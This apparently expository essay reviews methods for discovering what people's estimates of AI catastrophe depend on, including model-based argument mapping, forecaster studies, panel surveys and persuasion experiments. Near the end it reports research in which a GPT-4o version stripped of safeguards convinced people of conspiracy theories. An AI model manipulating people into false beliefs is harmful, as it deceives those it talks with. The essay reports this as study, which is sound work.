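The revision includes 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks and effects. The models labelled them optimistic, pessimistic or neutral, then compared optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones, 9,182 pairs in all. For each pair, they had to decide whether one person could hold both conclusions. In 82% of the pairs the answer was no, compared with 37% for arguments about jobs. (A hundred arguments on one side and 92 on the other would produce 9,200 pairs, so these comparisons are much weaker evidence than their number suggests.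 Truong and colleagues allow for this by resampling the arguments instead of the pairs.)

The models then listed the clashes between the two speakers' premises and picked out the "roots", the clashes that didn't depend on any other. To find them, the models judged whether one clash would disappear if the speakers settled another. For LeCun and Yampolskiy, the models found seven clashes, three of them roots. The two men disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for people to add safeguards along the way, whether well-behaved AI systems could stop rogue ones, and whether past success with countermeasures is relevant to a disaster that allows no second chance. The other four clashes, such as whether better systems are also safer, depend on the first root.

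Truong and colleagues trace disagreement about existential risk across the podcast to causal premises about design and emergence. Optimists think people can design AI systems to behave as intended, while pessimists expect advanced systems to develop properties that their designers can't anticipate. The researchers found little disagreement about moral values.

They also found that pessimistic conclusions had more premises than optimistic ones across all topics. This fits what some skeptics in the 2023 collaboration complained about, that the case for extinction needs many steps. But the reason may be that guests with alarming views have to justify them at greater length.

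### How far to trust the models' reading

Two doctoral students extracted the arguments from 30 summaries by hand and then reviewed the models' versions. In an earlier round, one of them noticed premises that the models had altered. In the latest round, neither student found an invented premise, and 196 of the 200 arguments passed without reservations. Both students worked from summaries that the models had written, so they couldn't have noticed anything important that was missing from the summaries.

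That check covered only the extraction. For the later steps, Truong and colleagues report how often the models agreed. On existential risk, DeepSeek and Claude found the same clash 74% of the time, and when they did, they gave it the same type 85% of the time. They therefore agreed on both the clash and its type in at most about 63% of cases. Even perfect agreement wouldn't prove them right, since two models can make the same mistake.

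The types matter because the main conclusion is about causal premises, which are hard to separate from factual ones. In the first version, the models classed LeCun's claim that intelligence doesn't inherently lead to a desire for domination as factual, although it is about what intelligence causes. In the comparison with Yampolskiy, two of the three roots involve his premise that existential risks allow no second chance, but the models classed one root as causal and the other as factual.

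In the first version, forecasts about existential risk almost always depended on unstated causal or definitional premises, which the models supplied on the assumption that the speaker was coherent. This is a sensible way to complete an argument, but it can't distinguish a premise the speaker relies on from one that only the argument needs. If a guest felt uneasy about AI first and found the argument later, the completed argument would look the same. The models may also supply causal premises too often. In earlier research that Truong and colleagues cite, language models identified the sources of conflicts nearly as well as people did, but attributed too many of them to differences in causal beliefs.

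Truong and colleagues don't claim to know why anyone came to hold a view. They assume that guests were trying to be coherent, but not that they were sincere, and they recorded whether a conclusion was optimistic or pessimistic rather than a probability. A "root" is therefore a belief that a guest's other beliefs logically depend on. If LeCun persuaded Yampolskiy that AI would progress gradually, Yampolskiy ought to drop several other objections, but his estimate of the chance of catastrophe might not change.

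### Research on introspection

The classic case for doubting people's explanations of their own judgements is *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one of their experiments, shoppers examined four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and chose the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

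Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often can't observe the process that produces their judgements, so they explain them with a plausible theory about what would influence someone. Outsiders who hear only a description of the situation tend to offer the same theory.

Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes* (1978) that this was an unfair test. The experimenters could detect an effect by comparing many people, but each participant could draw on only one experience. Smith and Miller thought researchers should ask when people can report the causes of their judgements, not whether they ever can. Ben Newell and David Shanks, in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making* (2014), questioned the stockings experiment. Shoppers who inspect identical pairs one after another may favour the latest pair as long as it seems no worse than the one before.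 If so, position mattered only because it set the order of inspection, and a shopper who denied choosing by position was telling the truth.

In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can accurately report thoughts they still have in mind, as when they think aloud while solving a problem, but are less reliable when they explain themselves afterwards. By this standard, a rationale that a forecaster writes while making a forecast is better evidence than a podcast guest's explanation of a view held for ten years. But even a perfect record of conscious thoughts could leave out the influence of temperament or friends' opinions, two of the main alternatives to arguments as explanations of AI catastrophe estimates.

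### Three forecasters who credited politics

The 2023 adversarial collaboration allows a rough comparison between predicted and actual changes. The concerned group had expected to learn little from AI policy. Its median scores for five policy questions ranged from 0% to 0.71% of the maximum. The highest score was for the question about an intergovernmental AI safety organisation that included the US and China.

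Rosenberg and colleagues report that six concerned participants lowered their estimates during the study, and three of them cited the political response to AI. Their estimates fell from 60% to 30%, from 25% to 20% and from 21% to 18%. The participant who went from 60% to 30% cited a shift in public attitudes that had led to a joint statement by leading figures in the field. Of the other three who lowered their estimates, one cited evidence about past extinctions, one now thought it more likely that AI would take over without causing an existential catastrophe, and one gave no reason.

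The concerned group's mean estimate fell from 28.4% to 23.8%. The three participants who cited politics account for about three-quarters of that fall, and one of them, who started at 60%, accounts for more than half of it. If they were right about their reasons, politics lowered the group's average far more than the debate did.

These changes don't necessarily contradict the low scores. If we measure them with the formula behind the value of information (VOI), the fall from 21% to 18% comes to 0.5% of that person's maximum, the fall from 25% to 20% to 1.2%, and the fall from 60% to 30% to 27%. VOI is an average over both possible answers to a question, so a single piece of news can exceed it. The two smaller changes are roughly what we would expect from the policy scores, but the largest is far larger than that.

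An estimate can also change before an event happens, because the event has become more likely. If the conditional forecasts stay the same, then

change in P(U) = change in P(C) × (P(U|C) − P(U|not C))

In the one-hour question about US regulation, the concerned group's median estimates were 18% if the US adopted the listed policies and 27.8% if it didn't. To lower an estimate by three percentage points, the chance of adoption would have to rise by about 31 points, from the group's median of 36% to 67%. That is a large change for eight weeks, although smaller changes in the chances of several policies could add up. With these figures, no change in the chance of adoption could lower an estimate by 30 points, since the two conditional estimates are less than ten points apart. (The person who started at 60% may have given a wider pair.)

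The forecaster who went from 21% to 18% instead reported thinking more about regulation and what society might do to prevent a catastrophe, and wrote, "I did not really include this as part of my original model". A conditional forecast measures how an estimate depends on an event in the person's current thinking, so a low score may mean only that the person has barely considered the event. The study's own questions about policy may have prompted the new thinking.

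The three may also have been wrong about their reasons. They may have cited politics because AI policy was in the news that spring and new evidence is a respectable reason to change one's mind. Eight weeks of arguing with skeptics may have influenced them in ways they noticed less or were less willing to admit. Five concerned participants saw the same political events and didn't lower their estimates, though the three may have given politics more weight.

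Nisbett and Wilson's work suggests a test in which researchers give outsiders a list of what happened in April and May 2023, including the debate, and ask what probably made a worried forecaster less worried. If most outsiders chose politics, the forecasters' explanations might be good guesses rather than observations of their own thinking. The explanations could still be correct, because a plausible cause is often the real one.

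### What scientists report after working with opponents

Researchers have used adversarial collaborations in other fields, mostly to settle disputes about experiments. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025), Isch, Tetlock and Clark surveyed or interviewed 29 people from 13 such projects. When asked whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, about 34% reported a change and 24% reported none. The other 41% gave more complicated answers, for example that the work had shown when each side's theory held. Nobody said the results favoured the other side, and five complained that their opponents had changed too little.

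The 34% is not a reliable measure of how often these projects change minds. The question was about both sides, so some people may have been reporting a change in their opponents. The researchers contacted 87 people, and all who replied came from projects that had finished or nearly finished. Isch and colleagues had no record of what anyone believed beforehand, and recommend that future studies survey people before and after.

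The AI collaboration did record estimates before and after, and 15 of the 22 participants changed theirs at least slightly. The forecasters were not necessarily more open-minded than the scientists, because someone who went from 21% to 18% counts as having changed but might well answer "not really" if a researcher asked whether the project had changed their beliefs.

### Asking the same people again

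A panel survey asks the same people the same questions more than once. Researchers can then compare each person with their earlier self, which removes the influence of anything about them that stays the same. Suppose that a person's estimate, in log odds, is

E = a + b × x + c + error

Here x is a belief, such as how soon the person expects human-level AI, and b is its effect. Everything stable about the person, such as temperament or training, goes into a, and c is the effect of news that influences everyone equally. Subtracting the first survey from the second gives

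change in E = b × change in x + change in c + change in error

Comparing each person's estimates over time removes the effect of stable traits, even those nobody measured. Researchers can also remove the effect of news that everyone saw by comparing people whose belief changed with people whose belief didn't.

In the invented survey of 100 forecasters, expecting human-level AI by 2040 was correlated with high estimates only because members of one social circle tended to hold both views. Suppose ten people outside the circle who had expected human-level AI later change their minds and expect it by 2040, but remain outside the circle. The number of them with high estimates is one both before and after the change. A panel survey, which questions the same people repeatedly, would correctly find that expecting human-level AI sooner had no effect on their estimates, whereas a single survey suggested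 that it did.

Panel studies can't rule out a confounder that changes between surveys. If someone joins a social circle and picks up both the belief and a higher estimate there, the two will rise together although neither affected the other. The change in the estimate could also have caused the change in the belief. Frequent surveys could show which change came first, but two surveys a year apart usually couldn't.

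Random errors in people's answers also cause more trouble in a panel, because most of what people believe stays the same and drops out, while the errors remain. If ρ is the share of the variation in answers that reflects real differences between people, and r is the correlation between the two surveys, the share of the variation in *changes* that is real is

(ρ − r)/(1 − r)

when both surveys are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated. With ρ at 0.8 and r at 0.7, this is only a third. Errors of that size in the answers about x would shrink the estimated effect of the belief to 80% of its true size in a single survey, and to 33% in a panel.

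### Checking the 2023 forecasts

A panel is especially useful if its members have said in advance how they would react to events, as the 22 forecasters did. The estimates that Rosenberg and colleagues published stop in May 2023, when the project ended and before any of the questions were due. Nearly all of the questions run until about 2030.

Some of these questions can be answered yes before their deadline, as soon as an event such as a war between major powers or an enforced pause in AI research happens. A no usually has to wait for the deadline, so hardly any can be answered no in late 2026. Other questions depend on measurements that researchers will make only around 2030, such as the median superforecaster's estimate or average US growth since 2023. The first questions to be settled will therefore mostly be about things that happened, so they will be an unrepresentative sample for judging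 how well people predicted their own reactions.

Researchers can still test some of the forecasts before 2030. On the METR question about self-replicating AI, Yael gave a positive finding by the end of 2030 a 31.5% chance. If the finding was equally likely to come at any time, and it hasn't come by the end of 2026, Yael should now give it about an 18% chance. Yael's conditional forecasts then imply that the estimate of catastrophe should have drifted down from 22.9% to

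0.18 × 30.5% + 0.82 × 19.4% = 21.4%

That is a fall of only 1.5 percentage points in three and a half years. Carlsmith's estimate varies by more than that with his mood, so researchers could learn little from one person's answer and would have to average over many forecasters.

A positive finding would allow a sharper test, because the concerned forecasters predicted that it would move their estimates in opposite directions. Xander expected to go from 35% to 45%, because dangerous AI would be arriving sooner. Ume expected to go from 60% to 3%, because the finding would be a sign of safety. Both would hear the same news at the same time, so a general change of mood about AI couldn't easily explain why one estimate rose and the other fell. If Ume's estimate rose along with Xander's, Ume's reaction would not match the reasoning Ume had given.

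## Experiments that try to change a belief and measure the estimate

In an experiment, researchers can choose which belief to change and compare people who heard a piece of news with similar people who didn't. They can't do either by waiting for events, because news about AI reaches every forecaster at about the same time, mixed with other news.

Suppose researchers toss a coin for each of 1,000 people to decide who reads an essay arguing that human-level AI will arrive by 2040. Afterwards, the readers' estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe average 12%, and the others' average 10%. Random assignment spreads confounders, including unmeasured ones, about equally across both groups, so if the difference is too large to be chance, the essay must have caused it.

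The coin flip only assigned the essay, which may have changed more than one belief. Some readers may now expect AI sooner, but they may also have decided that its makers are reckless, or guessed that the researchers were hoping for a higher number. The two-point difference is the combined effect of all these changes.

### Four readings for AI experts

Field included such an experiment in the survey of AI experts. Each respondent read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings: an excerpt on alignment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell; Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, which is mostly about other technologies; and a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of Carlsmith's reviewers. The fourth, a WIRED article about preventing the malicious use of AI, served as the baseline because it didn't mention AGI or existential risk.

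After the reading, respondents agreed slightly less that catastrophic risks are overstated and slightly more that researchers should be concerned about them, but Field found no significant effect. They found Russell's excerpt the most convincing, though the texts produced similar responses. Field interprets this as a sign that respondents' worldviews are robust to new arguments.

The experiment was too small to support that interpretation. With n people in each of two groups, the smallest difference that a study has an 80% chance of detecting, in standard deviations, is about

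d = 2.80 × √(2/n)

Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per text, so the smallest difference between texts that the study could reliably detect was 0.84 standard deviations. On the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, that is a full point on the five-point scale, equivalent to every reader of one text moving from "neutral" to "disagree" while nobody else moved. Few five-minute readings could change answers that much. To detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, Field would have needed about 390 people per text.

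Respondents also rated the statements beforehand, so an analysis that adjusts for those ratings would be more sensitive. If the earlier and later ratings correlated at 0.8, the detectable difference would fall to about 0.5 standard deviations, which is still large. The experts may be as hard to persuade as Field thinks, or the texts may have had moderate effects that the experiment missed.

### A talk at Harvard

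*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Greg Kestin and Nate Soares, compares the Harvard audience's estimates from before and after the event. Soares gave a 13-minute talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. A 35-minute conversation and questions from the audience followed. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, led the conversation and raised counterarguments. About 180 people came, and 89 of them answered the same questions before and after. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. These estimates are conditional, because the question asked people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

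The table leaves out one person who had never heard the arguments before.

| How much they had heard about the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

About nine-tenths of the total rise came from the 46 people in the top two rows, most likely because people who knew the subject had already taken Soares's arguments into account. Starting estimates had no significant correlation with how much people had heard, so those who knew the subject weren't simply too worried already to go any higher.

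Kestin and Soares suggest that experts responded more to the counterarguments, such as the idea that language models may be easier to align because they learn from human writing. But only two of the ten experts changed their answers, and both would move downwards a quarter of the time if experts were equally likely to move in either direction. The survey asked about familiarity only after the event, so some people who had just changed their minds may have concluded that they hadn't known much before.

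The study had no control group, so some of the rise could have come from social pressure, which Kestin and Soares acknowledge, or from thinking about the question for an hour. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If they were less impressed and left early, the average for those who stayed would exaggerate the effect of the event. The organisers could have offered places at random to half of those who wanted to come and surveyed everyone.

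### Experiments with the public

A poll of the American public shows why a control group matters. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports asking people for the chance that very advanced AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment, showing them one of 11 arguments, and asking again. In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% gave the same answer. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points.

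One of the 11 arguments was a control, which said only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. People found it the third most compelling, although it ranked third from last at raising estimates, and AI Impacts concluded that it looked much like the others. So some of the change in estimates after the real arguments was probably noise or a reaction to being asked twice. In an earlier round, which listed counterarguments under each argument, three times as many people lowered their estimates as raised them.

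The argument from expert opinion did worst. It included the claim that experts give extinction a substantial probability, such as 5%, but participants' initial estimates averaged 24%. A commenter on the poll suggested that participants had moved towards the experts' number. If so, the argument reassured people it was meant to alarm, and a researcher who hadn't asked for their estimates beforehand would struggle to explain the result.

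*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three much larger experiments with 10,800 people in the US and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as an existential threat, while a control group read none. In the first experiment, the headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, but they also raised the rating for immediate harms by 0.18 points. When Hoes and Gilardi repeated this in their third experiment, the increases were 0.25 and 0.12 points, and the smaller one was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests.

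The headlines therefore seem to have changed at least one belief they weren't about. The rating is also ambiguous, because respondents rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each harm. Someone could think AI is quite capable of causing a catastrophe but unlikely to cause one.

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether wording alone changes people's views. They gave most of their 815 participants neutral articles about language models or recommendation systems. Half of these articles described the systems in human terms, such as saying that they "think", and the other half gave the same information without such language. The wording made little or no difference to people's views of AI, including their views on whether humans might lose control of it. More than 350 people read each kind of wording,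 enough to detect a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations.

Hou and colleagues report that the views of another 97 people changed substantially after they read articles about severe dangers from AI, including one that compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons. So a single reading session can change what people think about AI, which makes it less likely that Field's null result reflects a general resistance to texts. But the articles covered several dangers at once, so nobody can tell which of them had the effect.

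### How to isolate one belief

To find the effect of one belief, researchers need to measure it as well as the estimate. They ask everyone for both, give a random half evidence about that belief alone, and then ask for both again. Suppose the evidence raises the average probability people give to human-level AI by 2040 by 20 percentage points more than in the control group, and raises the average AI catastrophe estimate by 2 points more. Dividing one by the other gives

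effect of the belief = 2 / 20 = 0.1

Each extra point of belief adds a tenth of a point to the estimate. Economists call the randomly assigned evidence an instrumental variable. The method uses only the differences in belief that the random assignment caused, so people's temperaments and social circles can't bias the result. *Beliefs about Bots* (2025), a study of how employers plan for AI in white-collar work, used this method. *Beliefs about Bots* recommends measuring the belief immediately before presenting the evidence, and warns that using different questions before and after can badly distort the result.

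The calculation depends on an assumption called the exclusion restriction, which is that the evidence affects the estimate only by changing the belief in question. If the evidence has some other influence, the ratio becomes

true effect + (change in the estimate from other causes / change in the belief)

Suppose the participants share Ines's conditional forecasts of AI catastrophe: 10.5% if human-level AI arrives by 2040 and 8% otherwise. Evidence that raises their probability of arrival by 2040 by 20 percentage points should then raise their overall estimates by 0.2 × 2.5, or 0.5 points. If their estimates rise by 2 points, either their conditional forecasts were wrong or the evidence also changed something else.

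Researchers could find out by measuring other beliefs too. Suppose the evidence about dates also added 7.5 points to people's probability that developers won't be able to check an AI's aims. Suppose also that, in a separate random group, evidence about checking raised that probability by 20 points, didn't change beliefs about dates, and raised estimates of catastrophe by 4 points, or 0.2 points for each point of belief. Doubts about checking would then explain 7.5 × 0.2 = 1.5 points of the rise in the group that read about dates. The remaining 0.5 points would match that group's conditional forecasts, and the effect of the belief about dates would be 0.025 points for each point of belief, a quarter of the simple ratio. This works only if no third belief changed and the effects of the two beliefs are additive.

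If the control group receives no information, a difference in estimates could come partly from receiving any information at all. Researchers could avoid this by showing both groups real forecasts, with an early date for one and a late date for the other. This is easier for AI than for many subjects because experts disagree so much. But participants may also react to who made the forecast. An early date from the head of an AI company might make them trust AI companies less, which could raise their estimates even if their beliefs about the date didn't change.

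Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Mandel and Rinott (2025), in *Anchoring-Based Causal Design (ABCD)*, use anchoring instead of sources. Anchoring is people's tendency to give answers close to a number they have just considered. Participants judge whether a quantity is above or below a randomly chosen number, then give their own estimate. In a study of AI, researchers could ask one group whether human-level AI will arrive before or after 2035 and another whether it will arrive before or after 2080. Neither group would receive any information, true or false. Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues report that the anchor mainly affects the quantity it was used for and that the effect lasts for several days.

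However, someone who says 2045 instead of 2060 because of an anchor hasn't learned any reason to expect AI sooner, and may not connect the new date with the risk of catastrophe. A small effect on their estimate of that risk might mean that the belief about timing doesn't matter, or that the anchor changed their answer without changing their belief much.

### Whose beliefs the result describes

Even when the exclusion restriction holds, the ratio gives more weight to people whose beliefs changed more. Suppose half the participants have hardly thought about AI. The evidence raises their belief by 30 points, and each point adds 0.05 points to their estimates. The other half have followed the subject for years, so the evidence raises their belief by only 10 points, but each point adds 0.25 points to their estimates. The average changes are again 20 points in the belief and 2 points in the estimate,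 so the ratio is again 0.1, but the average effect of the belief across all participants is 0.15.

*Identifying Causal Effects in Information Provision Experiments* (Balla-Elliott, 2023) argues that this pattern is common because people whose decisions depend on a belief have a reason to learn about the subject before any experiment begins. Balla-Elliott reanalysed six economic studies with a method that weights everyone equally. The average effect was larger than the standard estimate in five of them, and more than twice as large in two. Experiments on AI risk could easily have the same problem, since the people at Harvard who knew the subject best changed their views least.

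Some people may also move in the opposite direction. For example, a forecast that gives human-level AI by 2040 a 50% chance may lower the belief of someone who started at 80%. *Interpreting TSLS Estimators in Information Provision Experiments* (2023) warns that, without further assumptions about how people update, the standard calculation can give some people's effects a negative weight. Researchers can separate people who started above the forecast from those who started below it by asking for the belief beforehand.

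Finding enough experts would be harder. If changes in people's estimates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, detecting a 2-point effect would take about 390 people in each group. The 2023 adversarial collaboration had 22 people in total. The survey of 2,778 AI researchers would have been large enough, but most of its respondents are not the informed people with extreme estimates whose disagreement needs explaining.

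### Why mediation analysis doesn't solve the problem

Researchers who have already given people a broad text on AI risk might try to separate its effects with mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable, here a belief. Suppose an essay raises the belief about 2040 by 20 points and the estimate by 2 points. Within each group, people's estimates are 0.1 points higher for each additional point of belief. A simple mediation analysis multiplies 20 by 0.1 and attributes the entire 2-point rise to the belief.

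The second number is only a correlation, because the coin toss determined who read the essay but not who held the belief. The toss put equal shares of any worried social circle into both groups, but within each group, members of the circle may still be more likely than others to expect AI soon and to give high estimates. That alone could produce the 0.1, even if the belief had no effect and the essay raised estimates by telling a frightening story.

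*Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* (2010) explains that nobody can directly test whether such confounding is absent, even in a randomised experiment, and *Semiparametric theory for causal mediation analysis* (2012) adds that randomisation can't guarantee its absence. Measuring every trait that people had beforehand wouldn't be enough, because the essay itself could create a confounder. For example, it might make some readers anxious, and the anxiety might make them both expect AI sooner and give higher estimates. *Sequential Transport for Causal Mediation Analysis* (2026) includes this kind of confounder among the things that researchers must rule out.

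Researchers can calculate how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to account for the result. If it would have to be implausibly strong, the belief probably affects the estimate. The instrumental-variable method avoids this problem because it doesn't use differences between people in the same group, but researchers using it have to assume that the evidence affects the estimate only through the belief.

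### Arguments tailored to each person's reasons

The same evidence won't be relevant to everyone. Some skeptics in the 2023 collaboration expected AI to remain a tool, while others expected it to take power but share human values. An essay about power-seeking AI would challenge only the first group's reason for a low estimate.

Psychologists have had the same difficulty with conspiracy theories. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024) suggests that factual corrections often fail because believers know a lot about their theory and different believers rely on different evidence. In a conversation, a language model can respond to the evidence each person relies on. In *Just the Facts* (2026), Costello, Pennycook and Rand tested which parts of these conversations matter. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. A model turned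 this into a single statement, which participants rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true) before and after talking with an AI that argued against it.

In one experiment with 903 people, belief fell by 14.6 points, compared with 1.4 points among people who talked to the AI about something unrelated. A single tailored message without further conversation lowered belief by 11.8 points. In another experiment, with 1,290 people, Costello and colleagues changed one feature of the conversation at a time. Belief fell by 10.9 points in the standard version but by only 3.8 when they told the AI to persuade without facts or reasoned argument. Presenting the conversation as a debate, warning people that the AI would try to change their minds, or halving the length of its replies made no detectable difference. However, each comparison could reliably detect only differences of at least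 6 or 7 points, more than half the standard effect.

The speaker's identity also seems to matter little, which is important for the exclusion restriction. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an expert instead of an AI, and found no significant difference in the effect.

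A study of AI catastrophe estimates could adapt this method. Forecasters would list their reasons and say how confident they are in each one. The researchers would choose one reason at random, and a model would send a short message with accurate evidence against it. The forecasters would then rate all their reasons again and give a new estimate. If people describe their reasons accurately, weakening the one they call most important should change their estimates more than weakening a minor one by the same amount. If both have the same effect, or neither has any, the reason people name as most important is a poor guide to what their estimates depend on.

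The effects would probably be smaller than for conspiracy theories. Boissin and colleagues found that belief fell by 5 points when people discussed other claims that experts reject, compared with 10 for conspiracy theories. Most cruxes about AI don't even have an expert consensus for the model to present. A skeptic who starts at 0.1% has almost no room to go lower, so researchers would need to measure changes in log odds.

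A large change would not show that the skeptic had been wrong, either. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* that a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards could raise belief in a conspiracy theory as effectively as it could lower it. Researchers only need the belief to change to find out what an estimate depends on. But they should still give participants only true information, and afterwards tell them the best replies to it.

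A chatbot that argues for taking AI risk seriously already exists, but its users' ratings can't show which beliefs change people's estimates. In *We've automated x-risk-pilling people*, its maker says that users who leave a rating may not be typical, and that some give it zero because they were already convinced. The chatbot also argues about the whole subject at once. In an experiment, researchers would have to check that each message kept to its assigned reason. Costello and colleagues used a language model to extract every factual claim from their conversations, and found about 26 in a typical one. If a message about when advanced AI will arrive included a few claims about careless developers, researchers couldn't attribute the change in the estimate to the belief about dates.
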